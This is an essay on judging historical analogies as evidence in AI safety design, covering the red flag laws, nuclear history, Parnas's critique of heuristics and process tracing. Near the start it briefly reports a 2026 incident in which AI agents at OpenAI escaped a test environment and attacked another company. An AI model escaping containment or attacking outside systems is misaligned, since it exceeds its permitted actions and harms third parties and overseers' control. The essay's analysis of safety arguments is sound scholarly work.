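# Using Historical Analogies as Evidence in Arguments about AI Safety Design

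## What historical analogies are and how AI safety arguments use them

A historical analogy is an argument that something true of a past case is likely to be true of a present one because the two are alike in some respect. In the debate about how to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe, company heads, researchers and their critics often compare AI with nuclear weapons, electricity, motor cars and computer viruses, and they quote the people who built the first computers. Some of these comparisons are only rhetorical, but others matter to decisions such as whether the law should slow AI development.

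Marc Andreessen, a technology investor on the board of Meta, believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He has compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which required a man carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) reviews the same history and supports speed limits.

A second example concerns an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI systems at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compared the incident to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that reached about a tenth of the machines on the internet. The worm led to the creation of an emergency response team for computer security. The Foundation concludes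 from this that institutions should build the capacity to respond to runaway AI and should not reflexively ban whole categories of experiment.

Other arguments start from an AI pioneer. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) begins with Joseph Weizenbaum, whose ELIZA program imitated a therapist by simple pattern-matching. Weizenbaum was troubled that people felt the program understood them even when they knew how simple it was. The paper then argues that developers should move away from general-purpose chatbots and towards tools for particular tasks.

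### The parts of an analogy

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds in two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves look alike. For example, a battery drives current through a wire much as a pump drives water through a pipe, though an electric circuit looks nothing like plumbing. Someone who sees this parallel can use what they know about pipes to guess something new about circuits. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, call the plumbing the source, the circuit the target, and the guess, which nobody has checked yet, a "candidate inference".

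A historical argument has the same structure. The source case is the past episode or technology from which someone draws a lesson, a general claim that they then apply to the target case, which is a present AI system, practice or rule. The lesson depends on a mechanism, the chain of causes that produced the outcome in the source case. Short comparisons usually leave the mechanism out.

In Andreessen's argument, the source case is the red flag law, the target case is any rule that would hold AI back, and the lesson is roughly that early caution about a new machine does more harm than good. The lesson follows only if the law held the motor car back, and Crooked Timber gives reasons to doubt that it did. Parliament introduced the rule because steam traction engines might frighten horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. When Parliament repealed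 the rest of the law in 1896, England had a few dozen cars at most. A defender of Andreessen could reply that there were so few because of the rest of the law.

The later history supports the opposite conclusion. Britain scrapped its speed limits in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. A 30 mph limit for built-up areas followed in 1935, this time with police to enforce it, and road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year. One year's fall is not enough to separate the effect of the limit from that of other changes on the roads. Even so, this history is at least as good an argument for safety restrictions as the red flag law is against them.

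People can draw opposite lessons from the same source, so naming a historical case settles very little until someone explains what caused what. The Foundation for American Innovation borrows the phrase "normal accident" from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex technologies will have accidents even under flawless management. The Foundation takes this as a reason to expect accidents and learn from them, but acknowledges that Perrow meant to suggest that society might redesign such technologies or give them up. Nuclear history has also been used to support different conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) presents it as a model for AI companies that inspect one another, while Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* treats it as a reason to expect little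 from international cooperation.

The target case in most current arguments involves a language model, an AI system that is trained to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task. An agent can therefore cause harm directly, while a chatbot's bad answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it.

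Safety design covers the choices people make to prevent harm when they build an AI system and set up the organisation and rules around it. These choices include whether an agent must ask a person before it deletes a file, who inside a company can stop a release, and what the law requires of both. Andreessen's comparison is relevant to the law, and Weizenbaum's experience is relevant to the product itself.

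### Suggestive use and evidential use

People use past cases in two ways. In suggestive use, they look to the past for ideas, questions or warnings, without claiming that it makes any conclusion more probable. In evidential use, they treat a past case as a reason to believe a claim about AI. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* makes nearly the same distinction between a heuristic function, where a similarity suggests beforehand that a thing may have some further property, and an argumentative function, where the similarity supports the belief that it does.

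A comparison with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger can be used either way. A blog post by Willison (2025) relays Johann Rehberger's argument about what Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation relaxes a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed standard becomes normal. Rehberger sees companies letting unreliable language model output trigger consequential actions, and skipping human checks because "it worked last time".

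The Challenger disaster can be used suggestively, to prompt an AI company to ask whether it is mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security. That question is worth asking even if AI and spacecraft have almost nothing in common. But someone who says that AI companies are heading for a disaster because NASA had one is using the analogy as evidence, and needs to explain why the same causes would produce the same result.

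Analogies can legitimately serve as evidence, provided people keep in mind how strong that evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* covers analogies both as aids to discovery and as the basis for arguments, and one of its examples is Charles Darwin. Breeders had changed domestic animals by selection, and Darwin wrote that this analogy, together with what was known of the struggle for existence and of variation, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". The analogy gave him a reason to consider the hypothesis, and he then looked for the rest of its support by asking whether it explained a large number of facts.

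Few people who say "AI is like X" are as careful as Darwin. The sentence doesn't specify how the two are alike or how much more probable the likeness makes any conclusion, so a speaker can move from illustrating a point to drawing a conclusion without noticing. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now helps run a large grant programme for "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand what AI does. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) quotes him: "There is no way to align fire. There is no way to align electricity." (Aligning an AI system means making its behaviour match what people intend.) Zaremba said next that we need to be resilient to the outcomes.

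Zaremba's comparison with fire is sensible enough as a suggestion to look at what fire brigades and building codes do and ask what the equivalent would be for AI. It could also be read as an argument that alignment cannot be the main answer for AI because it was never available for fire. That argument fails because developers train language models and nobody trains fire, so the two differ in the very property in question. Zaremba had just said that even the safest models would not solve the problem of lost jobs, so he may have meant only that alignment is not enough. That claim is much easier to defend and doesn't depend on the comparison.

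Readers can check whether an analogy is used as evidence by removing it and seeing whether the conclusion loses any support. If it does, the analogy was used as evidence, even if the speaker later says it was only an illustration.

Some uses are hard to classify as suggestive or evidential. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and identifies several uses that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Authors borrow concepts from nuclear history, draw warnings from it about what will not work, and use its boldest proposals to make similar ones for AI open to discussion. Borrowing concepts and proposals is suggestive. Some warnings show that a past success depended on a condition AI lacks, and Hatz points out that these rely on the difference between the cases. Warnings that a plan failed once and would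 fail again are evidential, because they require the same cause of failure to be present in both cases.

### How comparisons shape policy

A comparison can influence a decision even when nobody defends it as evidence. Matthijs Maas collected the scholarship on this in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), which lists 55 analogies for AI. Some describe what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick) and others how it works (an evolutionary process, a pattern-matcher). The rest describe how people relate to it, what they use it for, and its side effects. Most are metaphors that don't refer to a particular historical case, though the list includes nuclear weapons, electricity and the internal combustion engine.

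The Institute for Law & AI review finds comparisons at work at five stages, from the invention of a technology to the courtroom:

| Stage | An example from the review |
|---|---|
| What people invent | Soviet philosophers rejected the likeness between man and machine, and research shifted away from human-like thinking machines |
| How scholars study the effects | The likeness between software code and legal text drew legal scholars into studying code |
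| Which problems reach lawmakers | Vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, but similar framing did less against "killer robots" |
| Which remedies lawmakers consider | Treating AI as a "product" points to product safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development |
| How legislators and courts apply the law | A chatbot that judges liken to a search engine may share its legal protection, while one they regard as producing its own content may not |

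Much of the review's evidence that metaphors influence policy consists of case histories, in which a metaphor and a policy appeared together but other causes were also at work. A 2011 experiment it cites gives a better sense of the size of the effect. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health-style measures. A majority of the "virus" group still favored law and order, but it was smaller than the majority in the "beast" group.

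Maas worries most about analogies that people adopt without reflection. Choosing one hides the alternatives, and the chosen one may miss the trait that matters. In computer security, for instance, publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders, who can fix it. People who apply this practice to AI research assume that defenders can patch whatever a new capability exploits, but a weakness in society rather than in software may be very hard or impossible to patch.

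The review also says that an analogy cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable to a purpose. This seems right for suggestive use, but it is too lenient for evidential use, where an analogy relies on factual claims that can be false, such as the claim that the red flag law delayed the motor car.

### Why people turn to history at all

People use historical analogies despite their many pitfalls, mainly because advanced AI has a short record. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, so language models have been in mass use for about four years, and they have kept changing throughout. Worry about such machines is much older, which is partly why people still return to Norbert Wiener's warnings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts how the IBM expert Arthur Samuel disputed those warnings at the time.

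Some failures also cannot be tested safely. A laboratory can check whether a model will help with a dangerous request, but it cannot release an engineered pathogen or deploy AI agents on a working power grid to see how well everyone copes. Past disasters are a poor substitute for that experiment, but they did happen to real institutions. Hatz notes that history does not show what would have happened otherwise, and that a single case is a sample of one.

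Designers also have to make decisions before the evidence is available. A company that ships an agent this month must decide by then what the agent may do without permission, and postponing the decision leaves the current setting in force. Lawmakers face a similar problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI review, American export controls in the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" that treated the technology as far more static than it was.

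Other fields also rely on analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogy is sometimes the only justification available for a hypothesis. Its example is ethnographic analogy, which archaeologists use to interpret behaviour they can no longer observe.

### The worry that AI breaks the pattern

The opposite worry is that AI differs from earlier technologies in the respect on which the lesson depends. Zaremba unintentionally illustrates this in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He writes that AI is following "the same trajectory" as fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet, each of which brought real dangers before institutions caught up. But he later names speed as "one critical difference": resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but there are only years to build it for AI. If the earlier protections grew out of long experience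 of things going wrong, they depended on time that he says we will not have with AI.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two scenarios. In the first, AI is a "normal technology", and society adapts to it with familiar tools. In the second, superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) arrives at a speed "humanity has not seen before", and typical regulation may not do much. OpenAI recommends something modelled on the growth of cybersecurity "in either scenario". That may be right, but the precedent comes from the first scenario, and the second would not allow the time that cybersecurity took to develop.

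On the other side, Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that history contains no true singularity, meaning a break so sharp that familiar laws and institutions stop working. Societies eventually absorbed writing, the printing press, the Black Death and nuclear weapons. This record is less comforting than it looks, because only a civilisation that survived all of them could compile it. Absorption may also have depended on a human check that is now going away. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* points out that with the atomic bomb somebody still had to give the order, and that on a few occasions somebody refused.

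Makrehchi does not rule a break out either, and proposes five signs to watch:

- whether simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform
- whether the systems materially improve their own training without human oversight
- whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
- whether schools, labour markets and the law can adapt within years, before change overwhelms them in months

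The list has few firm thresholds, but it replaces arguing about whether "this time is different" with questions that can be answered. The answers may differ from one lesson to the next.

### The order of the steps

A careful judge of a historical analogy first writes out the source case, the target case, the lesson and the mechanism as separate claims, so that each can be rejected on its own. The judge then checks the history, because a lesson from events that did not happen as told needs no further work. If the argument relies on a pioneer, the judge separates what that person observed from what they argued and what they predicted. The judge next considers the choice of comparison, because one striking case may be a poor guide to its reference class, the set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency or an expectation. After that, the judge asks whether the mechanism also operates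 in the AI system and looks for independent evidence, which would still count if everyone dropped the analogy. Only a lesson that passes all these checks is ready to become a design requirement, something definite that engineers can build and inspectors can check. It may then be used in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The quick checks come early because they can prevent wasted work. For example, an afternoon spent checking the dates of the red flag laws can save months of work on a rule based on them.

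## Writing the argument out so that each premise can be tested

Most historical analogies about AI have the same basic form. The source case had features F and outcome O. The target case also has F. So the target case will probably have O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nearly this form and notes that true premises do not guarantee the conclusion.

The form on its own provides no support. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton calls it "bare analogy" and gives examples of its failures. Whales resemble fish in many ways, but they do not breathe through gills. Astronomers saw lines on Mars that looked like canals, but Mars has no canals. Sound and water waves both travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light must have one too, which they called the ether. That argument looked strong until relativity undermined it, and checking its form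 more carefully would not have exposed the mistake.

The form also fits two opposite lessons that people can draw from the motor car in Britain. If F is "a powerful new machine that alarms the public", O can be either the pointless early restrictions or the fall in deaths after the speed limit.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, rejects the obvious fix of judging an argument stronger the more features the two cases share and the fewer differences they have. He objects that many similarities are irrelevant, and takes an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

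A similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more now than it did then. But cold hinders life, so the argument is weaker for Mars today than for Mars in the past. A long list of ways in which AI resembles nuclear weapons is therefore very weak evidence until someone explains how each similarity relates to the outcome.

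### Hesse on likeness and causation

The philosopher Mary Hesse worked out a way to do this in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which compares the Earth and the Moon for somebody wondering whether people live on the Moon:

| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
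| humans | ? |

Hesse calls the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and the argument's conclusion always comes from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* explains that each neutral item is either a similarity or a difference, and people sort them as they learn more.

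Her table also separates two relations that the bare form doesn't distinguish. Each row shows whether the cases are alike in one feature, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected, usually as cause and effect. The cases are both round, but this doesn't support the argument because being round has nothing to do with sustaining human life. The argument fails because only one of them has air, which human life needs.

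Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy: the two cases must share observable features, the relations within the source must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack any essential feature or causal relation of the source. Bartha thinks the causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

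However, Franklin's case is a weak reason to relax the requirement that historical arguments about AI include a causal account. He could observe electricity as often as he liked, and he called for an experiment. Someone arguing from a single disaster has one observation and usually no experiment to propose, so without a causal account they have almost no support for their conclusion.

In *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964), Hesse points out a difficulty in her own approach. Setting aside a difference between two cases as irrelevant already assumes a causal law. For example, anyone who applies the red flag law to AI and dismisses the fact that it was written for steam engines on roads full of horses is assuming something about why Parliament passed it. The assumption may be right, but it should be stated as a premise so that critics can see it.

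### Bartha's two conditions and Norton's objection

Bartha's own theory starts from the column, in Hesse's sense, rather than the rows. He requires a good analogical argument to meet two conditions. The first is prior association, which means that the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome within the source case. The second is potential for generalisation, which means that there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

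He illustrates them with geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. To test this, Bartha would write out a proof of the result about rectangles, list the concepts and assumptions it uses, and check whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions, rather than ask how much a box resembles a rectangle. An argument from history rarely has anything as firm as a proof in the source case, but an account of how an accident happened can serve the same purpose, because a critic can use its steps to work out which differences matter. If an explosion depended on a valve that operators could not see, the critic can ignore differences in the colour of the control room but not in the position of the gauges.

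Norton thinks this improves on Hesse, but he considers the whole search for a better form a mistake. Each new version needs more conditions, and at the crucial moments someone still has to use judgement to weigh them. In his view, an analogical argument gets its warrant from a fact about the subject, which he calls the "fact of analogy".

His main example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon. Galileo saw through his telescope that bright points appeared in the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and grew until they joined the sunlit part. Sunrise on Earth lights mountain peaks before the plains, so Galileo concluded that the points were peaks. He used geometry to calculate that the tallest was about four miles high.

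Norton shows that Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon depended very little on the Moon's resemblance to the Earth, although it looks like a textbook analogy. The argument needed the fact that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on the Moon. Given that fact, Galileo could as well have compared the Moon to a person turning their head in a lamplit room, where the tip of the nose catches the light first. Through the same telescope, Galileo also saw depressions that resembled seas on Earth, but they hold no water. The comparison with Earth suggested both mountains and seas, but the shadows supported only the mountains.

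In his encyclopedia entry, Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal formal scheme exists for reasoning by analogy, but he objects that Norton leaves people with no criteria in the many cases where they are unsure of the underlying fact. In replies to his critics, Norton repeats that a pattern of inference works only where the facts support it, and that whether they do is a factual question.

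Bartha's complaint has force for arguments about AI, since the people who reach for history are mostly those who do not yet know how the AI system will behave. But both philosophers would send them to look at the same things: what connected the features to the outcome in the past case, and what is true of the system in front of them. The bare form has room for neither. A version that does has six lines:

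1. **History:** the source case had F, and O happened.
2. **Mechanism:** F helped to bring about O, by steps that the arguer can name.
3. **Target:** the AI system has F.
4. **No blocking difference:** nothing known about the AI system would interrupt those steps.
5. **Lesson applied:** so O is likely in the AI system too.
6. **Design rule:** so people should build or run the system in a certain way.

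Norton's point applies mostly to the third and fourth lines, which require knowledge of the AI system that history cannot supply. The step from the fifth line to the sixth also needs a premise, seldom stated, that the proposed rule would prevent O without unacceptable drawbacks.

### David Parnas's argument from early AI research

Real arguments are seldom laid out in this order. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, David Parnas used incidents from the early days of AI research to argue for rules about how people should build software. He had been programming for six decades and had learned about AI from some of the field's founders at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. His column mixes history, generalisation, remarks on the technology of the day and advice, and nine years later some of these have held up much better than others.

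His argument depends mostly on two stories. Around 1964 a graduate student named Robert Dupchak built a small box that played penny matching, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The box beat the students consistently, and they thought it must be very intelligent. But it only recorded its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew this could beat it.

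The other story is about a 1967 doctoral thesis on a program that supposedly understood both drawings and text. A user drew shapes with a light pen and typed questions, such as whether a triangle was inside a rectangle. The program worked when its author demonstrated it. Parnas, who sat on the examining committee, asked to try it himself and repeatedly found examples that made it fail. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that "the system was not designed for antagonistic users."

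Parnas witnessed both events, but they are poorly documented. Dupchak died before he could publish, and Parnas cannot give an exact date for the box. Parnas acknowledges these gaps. In a footnote to another story, about a German psychologist's joke mocking AI researchers, he says he was not there and cannot vouch for it. A careful reader can accept the drawing program as testimony from the person who ran the test and leave out the joke.

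Parnas generalises from these incidents to "heuristic" programs, which follow rules of thumb drawn from experience, with no theory behind them. He cites an early thesis that defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer", and he concludes that such programs are untrustworthy outside certain uses. That conclusion nearly follows from the definition, so no history could count against it. But in his footnotes he makes a testable claim, that people who write heuristic programs rarely work out the conditions under which those programs will fail. The drawing program is a fair example, because it failed beyond limits that its author had not described, and the demonstration stayed within them.

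The penny-matching box supports Parnas's argument less than he suggests. A player who chooses heads or tails at random will break even on average against any opponent. This method has the sort of mathematical guarantee Parnas recommends, but it would have done worse against the students than Dupchak's box, which kept winning. The incident therefore supports the narrower lesson that a heuristic can do better than a provably safe method against ordinary opponents and still lose badly to someone who has studied it.

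Parnas allows heuristics in two situations. A program may use one to choose between acceptable solutions or to decide the order in which it presents them. It may also use one to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists. Everywhere else, he wants people to be able to show that a program will behave correctly in any situation that might arise.

He also made claims about the technology of 2017. He wrote that nobody had solved character recognition, citing the puzzles in which websites ask visitors to type out distorted letters. He wrote that artificial neural networks, which learn from data through many simple connected units, could perform simple tasks, but that conventional programs were generally more efficient. He said there was no reason to think an artificial brain was a practical way to solve problems. He mentioned "several experiments" in support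 but gave no references.

| Kind of claim | What Parnas claimed in 2017 | How it stands at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| History | The penny-matching box won until people knew how it worked, and the drawing program failed on his examples | Unchanged, though it rests mainly on his testimony |
| Generalisation | Heuristic programs are untrustworthy outside two uses | Sound for a program working alone, but too broad where something reliable checks the output |
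| Generalisation | Programs that almost always work are dangerous because people learn to depend on them | Has lasted |
| Technology | Character recognition is unsolved | Failed |
| Technology | Neural networks are not a practical way to solve problems | Failed |
| Technology | Programs that learn may fail in unusual situations | Has lasted |
| Design rule | Prefer verifiable algorithms, and change the problem sooner than accept a heuristic | Good advice where such an algorithm exists, and expensive where none does |

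The claim about character recognition was doubtful when he made it. Google had announced in 2014 that its software could read the hardest distorted-letter puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and language models now routinely read photographs of handwriting. The claim about neural networks failed more completely, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them.

These failures weaken the design rule but not the warning about untrustworthy programs, because the drawing program's hidden boundary had nothing to do with how well machines read letters. Parnas could ask designers to give up heuristics because he believed they would lose little. In one of his stories, a thesis presented an AI program that generated parsers, the parts of a compiler that divide a program into its pieces. Robert Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, could prove that known mathematical methods handled more languages than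 the AI program did, so designers lost nothing by refusing it. There is no such mathematical method for translating a letter or summarising a meeting, so anyone who follows the rule has to do without a tool for those tasks.

Parnas's answer to this was to change the task. A research laboratory with a contract to automate an assembly line could not build a robot that picked the right tool out of a heap. It eventually had workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it in a box and recorded where it was. Designers of AI agents can sometimes do the same, for instance by having an agent choose from a fixed list of actions. It is much harder to see how they could change the task when the task is a conversation.

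Parnas's warning about programs that almost always work has become more relevant as AI has improved. If a program gets one answer in five wrong, its users check everything and catch most of its mistakes, but if it gets only one in a thousand wrong, they stop checking. The more reliable program may still do less harm overall. Parnas was concerned that the people around it may miss a failure altogether or, if they notice it, be unprepared to carry on without the program. Johann Rehberger describes the same habit in his warning about skipped human checks.

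### A letter to the editor

Mixing different kinds of claim caused confusion soon after the column appeared. Uri Kartoun's published letter, *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, credited Parnas with the worry that AI could make humans superfluous and help authoritarian regimes. Parnas replied that he had only mentioned other people's fear that humans would become superfluous, and did not share it. His concern was that programs built by AI methods, without solid mathematical models, would be untrustworthy.

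Kartoun also argued from history that the simplest devices could be a much greater threat than any undefined "super AI", because a handful of leaders had controlled whole populations with swords, rope and horses, and the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had used knives. Written out in six lines, this argument has a different mechanism from the one in Parnas's column. People did harm with swords that worked as intended, whereas the drawing program harmed nobody but didn't work. Evidence about deliberate misuse cannot show whether a program is reliable, so the two men were not really disagreeing.

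Kartoun proposed that computer scientists develop an equation for AI risk, modelled on the Drake equation, which estimates how many communicating civilisations there are in the galaxy. Parnas answered that no formula could reliably predict the risk of using something that nobody had defined. He was right about AI in general, but his objection does not apply to a particular program doing a particular job, because people can count its failures. In his own column, he recommends asking specific questions of this kind, such as whether a computer can safely control a car's speed when following another car.

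### Whether machine-checked proofs refute the rule

A recent mathematical proof is a severe test of Parnas's rule. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

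Claude is a heuristic program by Parnas's definition, because it does not always get the right answer and nobody can list the conditions under which it goes wrong. Yet mathematicians can rely on its Riemann proof more than on most proofs that people have written by hand. The proof is therefore a counterexample to the claim that heuristics can never produce trustworthy results.

Parnas could point to his exception for heuristics that speed up a search, since Claude's guesses about what to try next made the search for a proof fast enough to succeed. But the wording doesn't quite fit, because he required a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. If Claude had failed to find a proof, that would not have shown that none exists. His exception for choosing between acceptable solutions doesn't fit exactly either, because Claude could propose unacceptable ones.

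Both exceptions exist because a bad guess would waste time or cause inconvenience but could not make the answer wrong. Lean gives the same protection by rejecting any proof with a faulty step, wherever the proof came from. It is also a conventional program that applies fixed logical rules, which is the kind of software Parnas trusts. The proof therefore shows that his rule is too strict, though it does not refute his main concern. A system can be trustworthy even when its largest part is a heuristic, provided that a verifiable part decides which results to accept.

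Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top, so people still have to confirm that this statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. That is manageable because a statement is far shorter than its proof. Most of the work that companies give to AI agents has no such statement. For example, nobody has written a formal definition of "delete only the files we no longer need" that a computer could use to check an agent's plan. Lean could also reject any number of bad proofs before anyone relied on one, whereas a check that runs after an agent has deleted the files comes too late.

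## Checking what happened and why, with nuclear weapons as the example

The first two lines of a written-out analogy are claims that something happened in the past and that certain features helped to cause it. Nuclear weapons are a good case for learning to check these claims because people in AI rely so heavily on analogies to them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Both details come from an essay that *Foreign Affairs* published in September 2026 and that the news site Minval carried in Russian translation.

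Szilard is best known for drafting the August 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for War on the Rocks, recalls that Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. In the popular version, the letter started the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. That version can serve as encouragement for people who want AI researchers to alert governments or as a warning for people who fear an arms race.

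### Checking the story of the letter

Anyone can check the story in an afternoon by reading the documents or the work of historians who have studied them. The letter is real, but Roosevelt responded by setting up a small advisory committee, which received $6,000 for its first experiments. The large American effort began about two years later, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

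The letter came before the Manhattan Project, but it probably did little to cause the project. People who retell history tend to confuse facts about what happened, like the first point, with judgements about why it happened, like the second.

A judgement about causes implies a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Useful counterfactuals change one thing that someone at the time could have done differently, and follow the consequences for only a few steps. If Einstein had refused to sign the letter to Roosevelt, the British would still have calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because two refugee physicists in Birmingham had begun that work independently of Roosevelt's committee. The American project would probably have started at about the same time. Counterfactuals that go much further, such as a world in which nobody ever built the bomb, are mostly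 guesswork.

Historical records can mislead because governments classify files and participants write memoirs with their reputations in mind. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the crew of a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships, but the story became widely known only some forty years later. A scholar who wrote in 1980 that careful deterrence had kept the peace could not have considered that evidence. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval uses this and other near misses to argue that the 81 years without nuclear war owe a good deal to luck.

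### Process tracing

Process tracing, as political scientists call it, is the main method for explaining a single case. The investigator lists the steps by which the supposed cause would have led to the outcome, works out what evidence each step should have left, such as an order or a budget, and looks for it. The investigator then does the same for rival explanations, because much of the evidence will fit more than one explanation.

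In the 1990s, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several tests for such evidence. In a hoop test, the investigator looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is true. For example, a burglary suspect must have been in town that night, so he is innocent if he was abroad, but his being in town is only weak evidence of guilt. In a smoking-gun test, the investigator looks for evidence that would be surprising unless the explanation were true, such as the stolen silver in the suspect's cellar. Finding the silver would almost prove his guilt, but not finding it is only weak evidence of innocence, because he could have sold it.

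The arithmetic behind both tests is Bayes's rule. The odds on an explanation after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true and divided by its probability if the explanation is false. With invented numbers, and starting from a 50 per cent belief, the tests work like this:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
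|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Nobody has numbers this exact for real history. Most mistakes come from neglecting the middle column. People ask whether the evidence fits their own explanation and forget to ask how well it would fit a different one.

The claim that Einstein's letter launched the Manhattan Project fails a hoop test. If it were true, money and staff should have surged within months, but the budget shows no such surge.

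### Whether secrecy slowed the bomb

The claim that scientists can slow a dangerous technology by keeping quiet about it draws on another of Szilard's campaigns. In early 1939 he asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing on fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and that spring published measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. The following year American physicists organised a system for holding back sensitive papers. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in 2015. By Hatz's summary, she found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his push for secrecy probably contributed to the later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their research.

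Graphite is the best candidate for a real effect. The first reactors needed a material that would slow neutrons without absorbing too many. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi learned at Columbia University that pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned instead to heavy water. Its only large source was a plant in Norway, and Allied saboteurs and bombers wrecked that supply.

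If secrecy explains the German choice, the Germans must have had no other way of learning that graphite would work. The explanation doesn't clearly pass this hoop test, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out in 1941 that impurities had spoiled such measurements. According to the historian Mark Walker, the army then judged purified graphite too expensive. News of an American success might still have changed the army's mind. But Germany gave its project far fewer resources than the United States did, so even with graphite it probably wouldn't have built a bomb before its defeat.

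Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Spies then supplied far more information than Flerov could have inferred. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. The similarity is smoking-gun evidence of a leak, because independent designers would be very unlikely to arrive at the same device.

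In 2022, Toby Ord used these leaks to respond to proposals to put off AI safety work until developers are about to build very powerful systems. According to Hatz, Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, key ideas would leak about as fast as they did in the war. Rival teams would therefore stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research.

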